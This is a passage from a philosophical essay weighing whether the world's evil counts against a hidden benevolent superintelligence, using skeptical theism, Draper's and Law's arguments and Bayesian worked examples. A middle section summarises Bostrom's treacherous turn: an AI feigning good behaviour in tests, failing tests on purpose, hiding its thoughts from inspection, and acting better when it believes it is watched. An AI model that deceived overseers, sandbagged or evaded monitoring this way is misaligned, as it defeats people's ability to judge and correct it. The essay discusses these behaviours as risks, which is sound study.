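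Some skeptical theists argue, with good reason, that we shouldn't repeat this calculation for every unexplained evil in history. Consider the theory that the Earth goes round the sun. One sunrise refutes the version in which the same side of the Earth always faces the sun, but the next million do no further damage, because the remaining versions all predict them. Similarly, a few unexplained evils rule out a ruler that always explains itself, and further ones count for little against a ruler that never does. But this leaves the defender with a ruler that never explains itself, which is only one of the ways a benevolent mind might behave.

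### The goods we know about

In a later version of his argument, Rowe reasoned that no good we know of would justify permitting the fawn's suffering, so probably no good at all would. A gardener reasons the same way if she concludes that no hot peppers flower in early spring because none of hers do. Her conclusion is reasonable if she has grown many varieties, but not if she has grown only habaneros.

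The philosopher Michael Bergmann argues that we may be in the position of the gardener with one variety. He says we have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods, and he says the same about evils and about the ways in which obtaining a good can require permitting an evil. He claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is representative.

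A finite ruler could have more of these unseen reasons than God. An omnipotent being has to permit an evil only when a good logically requires it. A superintelligence also faces practical constraints. It might know, for example, that ending smallpox earlier would have led, through a long chain of events, to a much worse war.

A benevolent superintelligence would want us to do well, and we know a fair amount about what that involves. It is hard to believe that dying of smallpox was good for its victims in some way that none of them noticed. If the superintelligence had reasons we can't see for allowing such deaths, they would more plausibly concern distant consequences or other beings.

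A defender also has to accept that Bergmann's theses would protect the ruler however bad the world was. Almeida and Oppy imagine discovering a billion other inhabited planets in our galaxy, where trillions of people live in unrelieved misery, and then the same in millions of other galaxies. They think it absurd to say that this would be no evidence against a perfect being. Rowe, quoted by Maitzen in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, similarly complained that even if human life were nothing but agony from birth to death, skeptical theists would have to say that we couldn't infer that God is even unlikely to exist.

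Skeptical theism is also a poor basis for the superintelligence argument because it undermines step 3, the claim that the world would look the same with or without the ruler. That claim is a prediction about a mind whose decisions we supposedly can't predict. If we have no idea how likely a benevolent superintelligence is to permit smallpox, we don't know P(E | B), and we can't claim that it equals P(E | not-B). We can conclude at most that we can't tell how strongly the world's evil counts against the ruler, which is weaker than step 4's claim that it doesn't count at all.

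### The novice and the grandmaster

Skeptical theists often compare us to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice knows that she wants to win, but when she gives up her queen, he can't see how that will help. He would be foolish to conclude that she had made a mistake.

The novice trusts the move because the player has beaten many strong opponents, and he will probably see her win this game too. Suppose instead that a stranger in a park, whose record he doesn't know, loses her queen and gets nothing obvious in return. If strong players do this in 1 game in 100 and weak players in 1 game in 5 (both numbers are invented), the novice can work out, without understanding the move, that the odds that she is a strong player have fallen by a factor of 20.

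Some theists believe they have other grounds for thinking that God exists and is good, which would serve the same purpose as a track record. Almeida and Oppy allow that a theist with such grounds could infer that God probably has unknown reasons for permitting evil. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing in a benevolent superintelligence. Its only record would be the history of the world, and whether a good ruler produced that history is the question in dispute. We don't even know that a superintelligence exists, and bad events can happen without anyone intending them.

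The defender might instead compare the ruler to a chess program. Programs have beaten the best human players for decades, sometimes with moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Here too, people trust the moves because the programs win. They can also test a puzzling move by playing on from the position.

### A mind that could explain itself

A young child can't understand why she needs painful surgery, but her parents can still hold her hand and tell her it will make her better. Rowe used this comparison against skeptical theists, who had introduced parents and children into the debate. He conceded that God might well have purposes beyond our understanding. But he thought a loving God would tell us about them, or at least comfort us if that were impossible, rather than let us "suffer in silence".

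Skeptical theists reply that God may also have an unseen reason for his silence. This is consistent, but it protects the theory by adding an assumption. Astronomers who believed that Mars went round the Earth similarly added smaller circles to its orbit to explain why it sometimes seemed to move backwards. An addition like this is less suspicious if there was already some reason to expect it. Wykstra's reason in God's case is that the creator of a universe whose physics is so hard to discover might have made its moral purposes equally hard to discover. That reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence that arrived from elsewhere or that people built, because it didn't design the universe.

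A superintelligence would presumably also be very good at explaining things, and human parents can already explain vaccinations to seven-year-olds. Even if a superintelligence gave us only a rough account of what it was trying to do and why it could not yet end smallpox, that would be far better than nothing, and a benevolent one would have some reason to do so.

The superintelligence's purpose might depend on our not knowing, as in a drug trial where patients are not told who is getting the real drug. But the patients know they are in a trial and have agreed to take part, and the doctors should stop it if one group starts dying much faster than the other.

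A superintelligence could have more unseen reasons than God, but its silence is harder to explain. I think the appeal to unseen reasons is therefore weaker overall for a superintelligence, which would need an unseen reason for saying nothing as well as one for each evil it permits.

### The same doubt about a friendly AI

John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), argues that skeptical theists and some people who fear advanced AI use the same kind of reasoning. Skeptical theists say that apparent evil doesn't show that a powerful being is bad, while those who fear AI say that apparent goodness doesn't show that such a being is good.

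His example comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could have almost any goal and might be powerful enough to decide humanity's future. He thinks it would not be enough to test a new AI in a closed environment and release it only after it had behaved well many times. A hostile AI would behave well during the tests so that people would release it, then turn against them once it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. It might even let its programmers destroy it, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

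Danaher, a lecturer in law, sees two ways to respond. One is to reject the treacherous turn as absurd. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then a dangerous one may already exist, and in 2015 Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might have been one. Danaher compares this suspicion to Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is right in a sense but impossible to live by.

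The other response is to take the treacherous turn more seriously than Bostrom does. In that case we should stop all AI research, since even an AI's apparent benefits might be part of its plan. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but he thinks people who debate AI risk need to decide how seriously to take scenarios that are merely possible.

One sensible way to test a hypothesis is to ask whether it predicts the evidence. Bostrom describes a motive that would lead a capable hostile AI to behave well in tests, so he can predict its good behaviour. Skeptical theists don't say what God's reason is, so they can't predict that he would permit the evils we see. Bostrom therefore has a prediction claim, in the terms used for the superintelligence argument, while skeptical theists have only a compatibility claim.

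Passing the tests still makes it less likely that the AI is hostile and bad at deception, because such an AI would probably fail.

Researchers can also examine an AI in ways that nobody can examine God. They know what data they trained it on and what behaviour they rewarded, they can save copies from each stage of its training, and they can study the computations inside it. Bostrom, whom Danaher quotes, answers that a clever enough AI would realise that people might be watching its thoughts and would adjust them accordingly. There may be a brief moment between when it first thinks of deceiving people and when it learns to hide the thought.

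This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a superintelligence. It is less serious for anyone inspecting the weaker systems that come first, which may be less able to control their own thoughts. Saved copies also give researchers another chance to find the moment Bostrom describes, provided the AI can't alter the copies.

Habdank thinks AI models behave better when they believe someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of good values than the same behaviour when the model thinks nobody is watching. The experiment he proposed in 2026 would measure the difference in behaviour.

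We can't do any of this with a hidden ruler from elsewhere, because we have no access to its code and can't tell which events it caused. If people built the ruler, its developers might still have records of its training, and we could learn more about its values from those than from the state of the world.

### Whether we should still prevent evils

If there may be an unseen reason to permit any given evil, perhaps we should permit it too. Suppose you see the man with the knife setting out to kill his neighbour, and you could stop him by locking a door. You would normally reason that you should lock it, because that would prevent a murder and you can find no reason not to. Almeida and Oppy point out that this relies on a noseeum inference, from finding no reason to there being none. If Bergmann's theses show that we can't make that inference about God's reasons, it is hard to see why we can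 make it about our own. Almeida and Oppy don't doubt that you should lock the door, so they think the theses must prove too much.

Maitzen defends this objection with a story about an armed tribesman who walks into a jungle field hospital and finds a stranger about to cut open his wife. It looks like murder, but the tribesman believes that some strangers save dying people by cutting them open, and that he wouldn't be able to tell if this was one of those cases. Maitzen thinks the tribesman is permitted to attack the surgeon but has no duty to. Skeptical theists want to say that we have a duty to stop murders, but Maitzen thinks their view leaves us only permitted to stop them.

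Bergmann and Michael Rea reply that God has commanded people to help one another, so theists can know what to do without understanding God's reasons. Maitzen answers that believers use their own moral judgement to decide which commands come from God and still apply. For example, Leviticus forbids clothes that mix linen and wool, but he suspects that Bergmann and Rea don't check for this when they buy a suit. In any case, a superintelligence that hides its existence can't give us commands in its own name.

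Another reply is that the ruler may have a reason to let us choose, rather than a reason to want the evil to happen. A mother may let her son do his homework alone, knowing he may get a bad mark, because she wants him to become responsible. She would be delighted if he did well. If the ruler is like her, we don't spoil its plan by locking the door. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but it depends on identifying the good the ruler wants. That good is our independence, which does little to explain why a ruler would let a baby die of an infection.

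One could also say that we have duties to help people whatever the consequences. Maitzen doubts that this helps skeptical theists, because they usually explain God's permission of evil by its consequences. He knew of no version of skeptical theism that appealed instead to God's hidden duties, and he could not see how one would work. Hendricks defends such a version, which he calls deontological skeptical theism, in *Skeptical Theism, God, and Evidence*.

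The best reply is that nobody knows most of the consequences of their actions, whatever they believe about God. If you pull a stranger from a river, one of his descendants may start a war or prevent one. You have no idea which is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out, and you should save him because he is drowning.

I think this answers the charge of paralysis, but it creates a new problem for the defender. Suppose that, for each evil, the considerations we can't see are as likely to favour preventing it as permitting it. We should then prevent the evils we can. The ruler can see the hidden considerations, so it will prevent the half where they favour prevention. It will also prevent some of the other half, because a hidden reason for permitting an evil has to outweigh the harm we can see. It will therefore prevent more than half of the evils it could, and the world would probably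 look better with the ruler than without it.

A defender could avoid this by supposing that one hidden consideration applies to all evils. But if that consideration is equally likely to favour helping or not helping, the chance that the ruler never helps is still at most one half. The evil we see would then be evidence against there being such a ruler, though perhaps only by a factor of about two.

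The defender could instead claim that hidden considerations usually favour permitting evil. But that would give us a reason to leave the door unlocked too, unless those considerations applied only to the ruler's help. In that case, the defender would have to explain why the ruler's help would be worse than ours, and the available explanations, such as our independence, don't explain the baby's death.

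### Whether we could trust what it told us

If a powerful being can have unseen reasons to permit evil, it can also have unseen reasons to lie. Descartes thought God could not be a deceiver, because deception always comes from a defect. Maitzen replies that the defect may be in the situation and not in the person who lies. If a murderer asks you where his intended victim is hiding, it is right to lie to him. For all a skeptical theist knows, God has an equally good reason to deceive us about nearly everything. Jonbäck reports a similar argument from the philosopher Bruce Russell, who thinks nobody can rule out such deception without giving up skeptical theism.

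For example, God might have made the Earth recently but made it look very old. We can't think of a good reason for such a trick, but a skeptical theist can't treat that as evidence that there is none. Bergmann replies that people can know things about the world without first proving that God isn't deceiving them. This is plausible for the age of the Earth, because we all trust our senses and instruments without such a proof, but much less plausible for things we could know only because God told us, such as what happens after death.

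A superintelligence that rules in secret would be especially hard to trust, because it would already be misleading us, either by disguising its help as luck or at least by letting us believe that nobody is in charge. If it announced itself tomorrow and explained why it had permitted smallpox, we would know that it had been willing to mislead us for years when it thought this was for the best, so its explanation might be misleading too. We would have the same reason to doubt a simulator that promised us a happy afterlife.

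A superintelligence could earn some trust by telling us things we can check, such as a mathematical proof that we could follow but would never have found, or the design of a vaccine that works. But Bostrom's hostile AI would do the same, so a long record of true statements would not prove that the next one was true.

Ideally, a superintelligence would let us check the explanation itself. A grandmaster can set the pieces up again and show a novice how every other move would have lost. Similarly, a superintelligence could try to show us what would have happened if it had ended smallpox in 1700, and historians and epidemiologists could at least check the first few steps.

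## How far the world's evil counts against a benevolent superintelligence

We don't know what would have happened if smallpox had ended in 1700, so anyone who wonders whether a benevolent superintelligence is in control has to judge from the world as it is. Bayes' rule gives how much this evidence should change their belief.

The rule multiplies your starting odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that a patient has an infection at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. The doctor then notices a rash that is six times as common in people with the infection as in people without it. The new odds are 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent.

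Only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities on the two hypotheses matters, so evidence can be very improbable on both and still favour neither. For example, nobody could have predicted Julius Caesar's career whether or not a superintelligence existed, and his career alone is no reason to believe in one.

### Pain and pleasure

The American philosopher Paul Draper used a comparison of this kind against belief in God in "Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists" (1989). One of his critics, Howard-Snyder, traces the strategy to Hume in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain* (1994). Hume's character Philo says that the first causes of the universe might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and malice, or neither good nor malicious. He considers a mixture of happiness and misery poor evidence for pure goodness or pure malice,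 and he also rejects the idea of good and malicious powers at war. He concludes that the first causes probably care no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

Draper calls his own version the hypothesis of indifference. It holds that "neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth" results from "benevolent or malevolent actions performed by nonhuman persons".

Draper's evidence is the pattern of pain and pleasure. Much of both is biologically useful. Pain makes an animal pull its foot out of a fire, and the pleasure of eating keeps it fed. A lot of pain does the sufferer no good, but Draper thinks biology explains nearly all of that too. Some is pathological, which means it comes from a part of the body that has stopped working properly, like the pain of terminal cancer. Some is of a useful kind but occurs when it can't help, like the pain of a person burning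 to death. Rowe's fawn suffers in the same way, because the nerves that help deer avoid fire keep causing it pain for days after the pain has stopped being useful.

Draper divides these facts into three groups: useful pain and pleasure in moral agents; useful pain and pleasure in creatures that are not moral agents, such as fawns and babies; and useless pain and pleasure in anyone. *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* (2014) explains that he combines them with the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probability of the first group by that of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given the first two. The likelihood ratios also multiply. For example, with invented numbers, if the three groups were 5, 2 and 5 times as probable on indifference as on theism, the whole pattern would be 50 times as probable.

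He expects ratios above 1 because the hypothesis of indifference gives no reason for pain and pleasure to work differently from hearts and claws, which serve survival and reproduction. God would need a moral reason for pain as well as a biological one, and could have made animals that avoided fire without being hurt by it. As far as we could have known beforehand, God's moral reasons might have produced quite a different pattern. Pain and pleasure do follow biological usefulness, but if they didn't, that would be less surprising on theism than on indifference.

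*Draper's Argument*, part of a book by Plantinga, grants that this argument improves on Rowe's in one respect, because it needs only a comparison and nobody has to judge how likely God is to permit a particular kind of evil. It also doesn't require the hypothesis of indifference to be true, or even probable. If two hypotheses can't both be true, the less probable one must have a probability below a half, and some third hypothesis may be more probable than either.

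A superintelligence would presumably count as a nonhuman person, so the argument applies with little change to a simulator that chose how nerves work, but it needs more adjustment for a ruler that arrived after pain had evolved. Such a ruler didn't make pain useful, and a kind one might leave useful pain alone, since people who can't feel pain injure themselves badly. It would have much less reason to leave useless pain alone. Chemists could make ether in the sixteenth century, but surgeons didn't start using it as an anesthetic until the 1840s, and a hint to one surgeon might have spared three centuries of patients the pain of surgery.

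Draper's argument counts against benevolent rulers that act, but not against one that never has. If God made us, our nature results from a benevolent action, so theism and the hypothesis of indifference can't both be true. But if a benevolent superintelligence found us here and has never done anything for us, nothing about our condition results from its benevolence, and the hypothesis of indifference would be true even though the superintelligence exists.

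### Replies to Draper

Howard-Snyder mainly objects that Draper treats the two hypotheses unequally. If the usefulness of hearts and claws leads us to expect useful pain on indifference, it should lead us to expect it on theism too, unless we know of a reason to think otherwise. Draper answers that God's reasons might, for all we know, be incompatible with useful pain. Howard-Snyder replies that we know of reasons that are compatible with it. God could give us pleasure because it is good in itself, and it would be no less good for also being useful. The reasons theodicies give for permitting pain are also compatible with its usefulness.

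This corrects Draper's wording more than it damages his argument. A reason compatible with useful pain shows that God could have produced the pattern we see, but Draper's claim is about how probable that pattern is.

Howard-Snyder has another objection, which he considers minor, but it weakens the argument more because it concerns the size of the ratio. Suppose you have 100 students, 51 women and 49 men, and one named Pat is coming to see you. You might bet a quarter that Pat is a woman, but you wouldn't tell anyone to expect a woman. He thinks Draper's reason for expecting useful human pain on indifference rather than theism is about as strong as that. A ratio of 51 to 49 would barely change anyone's belief. A ratio so close to 1 is plausible for useful pain but harder to believe for useless pain, at least where the ruler is able to relieve it.

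Other critics object to the comparison itself. Van Inwagen argues that, given his stories about God's reasons, we can't say which hypothesis makes the pattern more probable. Plantinga points out that these probabilities depend on what else a person knows, so Draper could be right about one person's evidence and wrong about another's. William Alston, another philosopher of religion, has questioned whether theism is a hypothesis that should be judged by how well it explains things. A defender of the superintelligence can't make Alston's objection, because the claim that a powerful machine controls the Earth is plainly a hypothesis about what the universe contains. Plantinga's point is also less helpful here, since hardly anyone claims to have encountered such a machine.

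Invented probabilities can show which disagreements matter. A referee of Howard-Snyder's paper complained that nobody can usefully debate the probabilities of such things in the abstract, which is a fair complaint about any precise figure.

### One benevolent mind in ten

Suppose you initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a benevolent superintelligence is in control and a 90 per cent chance that no superintelligence is. Suppose also that a world without one has a 20 per cent chance of looking much like ours. Then out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 have a benevolent superintelligence in control and 900 have none, and 180 of those 900 look much like ours.

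If the equal-likelihood claim is true, the probability of a world like ours is 0.2 with a benevolent ruler as well, so 20 of the 100 ruled worlds look like ours. Those 20 are 10 per cent of the 200 worlds like ours, so your belief in a benevolent ruler stays at 10 per cent.

Now suppose that only one benevolent mind in ten would leave things as they are, and that the rest would always improve the world enough to make it look different. Ten of the 1,000 worlds have a ruler that holds back. Those worlds go as they would have gone anyway, so two of them look like ours. None of the other 90 ruled worlds do. The probability of our world given a benevolent ruler is therefore 2 in 100, or 0.02. There are now 182 worlds like ours, two of them ruled, and your belief falls to about 1.1 per cent. In odds:

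1/9 × 0.02/0.2 = 1/90

The figure of 0.2 cancels out, and so would one in a billion, because a ruler that never interferes doesn't change the chance of the world containing this much evil. The answer depends instead on the fraction *r* of benevolent minds that would hold back. If you start with a 10 per cent belief in a benevolent superintelligence, your belief after taking the world's evil into account is *r* / (*r* + 9). That is 5.3 per cent if half of them would hold back and 0.1 per cent if one in a hundred would.

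The starting probability of 10 per cent is invented, like the other numbers. *The Alpha Omega Theorem* suggests setting the starting probability of each religious belief by the share of people who hold it. A reader objected that those shares have changed drastically over history. This method would also give a hidden superintelligence a starting probability of almost zero, unless believers in God counted as believing in it. But if one benevolent mind in ten would hold back, the odds shrink by a factor of ten whatever the starting probability. Someone who was 50 per cent sure should end at about 9 per cent, and someone who was 90 per cent sure at about 47.

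The defender will object that 0.02 is unfair because the claim was only ever about a benevolent mind with good reasons to hold back. On that hypothesis, our world is exactly as probable as it is with no ruler, but the hypothesis itself is still improbable. It covers 10 of the original 1,000 worlds, so it starts at 1 per cent. Two of those 10 are among the 182 worlds that look like ours, so it ends at 1.1 per cent.

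The world's evil raises the probability of the narrower hypothesis, that there is a benevolent ruler with reasons to hold back, from 1 to 1.1 per cent, so a defender could accurately say that the evil supports it. But the probability that there is a benevolent ruler at all falls by almost nine tenths. Similarly, when a friend fails to turn up for dinner, it becomes more probable that she is reliable and ill, since a reliable friend in good health would have come, but less probable that she is reliable.

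This is also why theodicies barely weaken Draper's argument. The argument also needs the premise that stories about God's reasons don't significantly raise the probability of the evidence given theism. A story may make the evidence quite probable if it is true, but it helps theism only to the extent that the story was likely to be true in the first place.

The dispute is over how likely a benevolent superintelligence is to have reasons never to intervene. The suggested reasons, such as freedom and the growth of character, explain some of the evil we see, but not the baby's infection. Judging by those reasons alone, a probability of one in ten seems too high.

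Skeptical theists would object to the 0.02. They deny that anyone can supply such a number, because the reasons we know of may be a poor sample of the reasons there are. If they are right, *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, and your belief after looking at the world could be anything from zero to 10 per cent.

Someone who thought every value of *r* equally likely would use the average, one half, and end at 5.3 per cent. A skeptical theist may refuse to take an average, on the grounds that it turns ignorance into a number. That leaves a range from zero to 10 per cent, and the defender's preferred answer is the top of it, where every benevolent mind would hold back. Belief can't rise above 10 per cent unless the ruler acts to make a world like ours more probable than it would otherwise be, for example by quietly keeping us out of a nuclear war.

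### Malevolent and indifferent rulers

In the example, a superintelligence could have only one character. A reader of Darklight's post pointed out that a newly built AI wouldn't know the older one's values, and would have to divide its probability among possibilities ranging from benevolence to evil and "paperclip maximizing" (the standard example of a goal unrelated to humans). Another reader suggested that a superintelligence might be a silent observer with no preference about whether there is life on Earth.

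We can move 20 of the 90 percentage points assigned to there being no ruler, giving 10 to an indifferent superintelligence and 10 to a malevolent one. If half of all indifferent superintelligences would have taken the Earth apart for materials or built over it, and the other half would never touch it, then a world like ours has a probability of 0.1 under an indifferent one. We also assume that malevolent superintelligences hold back as rarely as benevolent ones, one time in ten.

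| Who is in control | Belief before | Probability of a world like ours | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 70% | 0.2 | 90.9% |
| An indifferent one | 10% | 0.1 | 6.5% |
| A benevolent one | 10% | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| A malevolent one | 10% | 0.02 | 1.3% |

The probability of a benevolent ruler is slightly higher than before, at 1.3 per cent, only because the alternatives now include others that also predict our world badly. It is still far below the probability of an indifferent ruler. Someone certain that a superintelligence is in control could ignore the top row, and would then have to think it about 71 per cent likely to be indifferent and 14 per cent likely to be benevolent. To find the two equally likely, that person would have had to start out five times as confident in benevolence as in indifference.

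Nearly all arguments for a hidden superintelligence, such as those based on the age of the universe or the number of simulations a civilisation could run, support only its existence. They give no reason to shift belief from the second row to the third.

### The evil-god challenge

The table gives a malevolent ruler and a benevolent one the same 0.02. The philosopher Stephen Law has argued for a similar rough equality between an evil god and a good one. In *The evil-god challenge* (2010), he asks believers to explain why an all-powerful, all-good God is significantly more reasonable to believe in than an all-powerful, all-evil one. Most people dismiss the evil god immediately because the world contains too much love and laughter for him to have made it. Law calls this the problem of good, and asks why the problem of evil isn't an equally strong reason to dismiss the good god.

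A believer in the evil god could defend him by adapting the theodicies offered for a good god. Law (2024), in *Philosophers on God*, gives several examples. The evil god could have made puppets that always did wrong, but he prefers cruelty that people choose, so he sets them free and puts up with some kindness as a result. He gives people healthy young bodies so that age can take them away. He lets parents love their children because otherwise they wouldn't suffer so much when the children die. On this view the world is a place for destroying souls, the reverse of Hick's view that it is a place for making them. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, extends and defends Law's argument, and constructs mirror images of further theodicies and of the view that evil is merely an absence of good.

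Most of the excuses for a benevolent superintelligence would explain equally well why a malevolent one permits good. A malevolent ruler of limited power can't ruin everything at once. It needs dependable laws of nature, because torturers rely on fire to burn every time. Its purposes set no exact limit on how much happiness it can allow, so it has to draw an arbitrary line. A malevolent simulator can follow death with a hell instead of a heaven. It may also have reasons we can't see for permitting good, just as a benevolent mind may have for permitting evil.

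These mirror excuses also fail in the same places. In October 1977, one more infected traveller might have been enough to keep smallpox going. If a malevolent mind able to change most large events existed then, it let the health workers finish, although it could easily have stopped them. Smallpox therefore counts against a benevolent ruler because it lasted three thousand years, and also against a malevolent one because it ended.

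Some explanations of why a benevolent superintelligence would allow evil can't be reversed to explain why a malevolent one would allow good. A malevolent simulator would have no reason to seek our prior consent, and a ruler that wished us ill would not keep its distance out of respect for our freedom. Law grants that the Christian doctrine of original sin, which blames evil on Adam and Eve, has no obvious counterpart either. He thinks the doctrine is too implausible for this to matter much, and he claims only that the problems of good and evil are roughly symmetrical. Edward Madden and Peter Hare had gone further in a 1968 book, calling the two problems "completely isomorphic", meaning that they match point for point.

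Some asymmetries favour malice, too. Law suggests that an evil god might appear to different peoples, perform real miracles for each, and teach them contradictory religions so that they would fight. A good god would surely not reveal himself so misleadingly. For a superintelligence, malice explains hiding more easily than benevolence does. Darklight points out that nobody can attack an entity they aren't sure exists, but this gives a tyrant more reason to hide than it gives a benefactor, who would have fewer enemies.

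The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig replies that Christians don't infer God's goodness from the state of the world, because being good is part of what it means to be God. Law answers that his argument doesn't depend on how anyone came to believe in God. He asks why, if what we see is enough to rule out an evil god, it isn't enough to rule out a good one. He gives the same answer to those who think an evil god is logically impossible, since the good in the world would be enough to rule out such a god even if one were possible.

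A more promising reply is that the world contains much more good than evil, so the evidence against the evil god is stronger. Law doubts that anyone can measure this, and mentions the lives of wild animals. He adds that there might be ten times as much evidence against Santa Claus as against fairies, yet enough to rule out both. Even if the table's entry for the malevolent ruler dropped to a tenth of its value, belief in the benevolent one would still end at about 1.3 per cent.

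Perry Hendricks, whose version of skeptical theism appeals to God's duties, rejects Law's premise that the good in the world rules out an evil god. In *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, Hendricks (2018) argues that this "problem of good" fails. If we can't see all the reasons a powerful being might have, the good in the world gives us no grounds for dismissing an evil god, so Law can't use the absurdity of an evil god to argue against a good one.

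This is consistent, and it sounds less strange when said of a superintelligence than of God, because many sensible people worry that a malevolent or careless AI could one day take control. But a defender who says that wars and epidemics are no evidence against a benevolent ruler would also have to say that friendship and vaccines are no evidence against a malevolent one. Nothing anyone could observe would then be a reason to hope for a benevolent ruler rather than dread a malevolent one.

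One of the two rulers may still have been more probable than the other to begin with. If people built the superintelligence, they probably meant it to be benevolent, and few engineers would set out to build a malevolent one. That is a reason to put more than 10 per cent in the third row of the table and less in the fourth. We still don't know how much to put in the second row, since engineers who try to build a benevolent mind and fail may well produce one that doesn't care about us. The argument from the builders' intentions doesn't apply to a ruler from elsewhere, because we know nothing about who built it.

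### The argument from progress

Darklight favors benevolence over malevolence because life has been getting better. Law says that for almost all of human history, children had little better than a fifty-fifty chance of reaching adulthood. The United Nations estimates that under-five deaths fell from more than 90 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37 in 2023, when about 4.8 million children under five still died. Extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day, has also fallen. The Bank estimates that it affected more than two in five people in 1990 and about one in ten, or roughly 800 million, in 2025.

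Darklight concedes that the world may look bad now, but recommends looking at its "temporal derivative or gradient", meaning the direction in which it is changing. If a dominant superintelligence is steering history, we should be able to infer what it wants from that direction. Humanity seems to be heading somewhere better, so the superintelligence is more likely to be benevolent than malevolent.

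This is reasonable as a comparison between those two rulers. Suppose two centuries of progress are five times as probable under a benevolent ruler as under a malevolent one. The table's probabilities are for the world as a whole, including its progress, so we should then cut the malevolent ruler's from 0.02 to 0.004. Its share falls from 1.3 to about 0.3 per cent. The benevolent ruler's share stays at about 1.3 per cent, because nearly all the rest belongs to the top row, where nobody is in control, and progress is no surprise in that case.

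The top row has a good explanation of progress, which is that people achieved it. Fewer children died as their parents and governments obtained clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and a cheap mixture of sugar, salt and water that keeps a baby with diarrhoea alive. Much of the fall in poverty happened in China after its government let farmers and businesses sell more of what they produced. Progress reversed when human efforts faltered or met something new. Child mortality rose in parts of southern Africa in the 1990s as AIDS spread, and fell again once drugs could stop mothers passing the virus to their babies. Extreme poverty rose in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic closed businesses around the world.

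The timing of the fall in child mortality is hard to explain if the ruler has been here all along. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and child mortality has fallen steadily for perhaps the last 200 years, less than 0.1 per cent of that time. Before then, the gradient was close to flat and very roughly half of all children died, which comes to tens of billions of them. If the gradient shows what the ruler wants, the ruler apparently wanted nothing in particular for almost all of human history. Darklight could say that the long wait was preparation for a better future, but it is hard to see how telling midwives to wash their hands a few thousand years ago would have made that future worse.

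A superintelligence that took control around 1800 would fit the timing much better. But its help would have to look exactly like human medicine, arriving no faster than people could discover it and reaching rich countries decades before poor ones. A benevolent one that could choose where to begin would presumably have started with the children in most danger.

Whether the world is getting better also depends on what one measures. Over the same two centuries, people have built weapons that can destroy a city in a second and have moved billions of pigs and chickens into cages and sheds. The treatment of these animals would reflect badly on a ruler that cares about them. It would be a double standard to count the fall in child mortality as a sign of the ruler's wishes but not count these changes.

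Citing progress as evidence of a benevolent superintelligence also conflicts with step 3 of the argument, that the world would look the same whether or not one was in control. Falling child mortality can be evidence of a benevolent ruler only if it would have been less likely without one. A defender who credits the ruler with this fall is therefore saying that it has made a visible difference, and must explain again why it didn't prevent the 4.8 million child deaths in 2023.

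## What observations could tell the cases apart

Someone who thanks a hidden ruler for every improvement and excuses it for every disaster resembles an explorer in Antony Flew's short paper *Theology & Falsification*, first published in 1950. In Flew's story, two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one decides that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch but see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. He then explains that the gardener has no scent and no body to shock. His companion asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

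Flew held that to assert something is to deny its opposite. We can therefore find out what someone is claiming by asking what would count against it, and if nothing would, they aren't claiming anything. Few people set out to make an empty claim. They qualify a bold one a little at a time and may not notice when none of it is left. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications".

A reader of *The Alpha Omega Theorem* asked Darklight much the same question, whether people could stop worrying about rogue AIs and paperclips if a benevolent superintelligence already dominates the universe. Darklight was "fairly confident" that some benevolent superintelligence would step in against a "Paperclip Maximizer", though the fight might do a lot of damage. Defenders of a hidden ruler seldom make such a bold prediction. But Darklight ended the same reply by saying there was "no guarantee" that such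 AIs wouldn't arise "to provide humanity with yet another lesson in humility".

Darklight could reasonably say that a ruler would probably act but might not. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain doesn't guarantee rain. If Darklight were 80 per cent confident that the ruler would stop a runaway AI that people could not, then a runaway AI that nobody stopped should cut the odds on the ruler by a factor of five. The lesson in humility is what spoils the forecast, because it makes the disaster something the ruler may have wanted. (The forecast would also be awkward to check, since a successful paperclip maximiser would leave nobody to record the result.)

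Two philosophers replied to Flew in a symposium, *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). R. M. Hare conceded Flew's point about assertions but thought that a belief could matter without being an assertion. He imagined a lunatic who is sure that all university lecturers want to murder him and takes any friendliness from them as cunning. Nothing could refute his belief, but he lives very differently from everyone else.

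Basil Mitchell's reply, a parable, is more useful here. In an occupied country, a partisan spends a night talking to a stranger, who says he secretly commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him. The partisan is completely convinced. Later he sometimes sees the stranger helping his friends, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing them over to the enemy. The partisan keeps his faith but admits that the arrests count against it. Mitchell thinks that how long he can keep it before it becomes silly depends on the impression the stranger first made.

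In Mitchell's parable, the partisan trusts the stranger after spending a night talking with him. Nobody has had such a conversation with the superintelligence, so its defenders have less evidence to draw on. But Mitchell is right that evidence can count against a belief without disproving it. Flew asked for a disproof, whereas a useful test needs only an observation whose probability depends on whether a benevolent superintelligence is in control.

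### Catastrophes narrowly avoided

A ruler that tolerates ordinary suffering might still refuse to let humanity destroy itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nuclear powers have been through ten crises and that each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. If nobody was protecting us, the chance of getting through all ten without a war was

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

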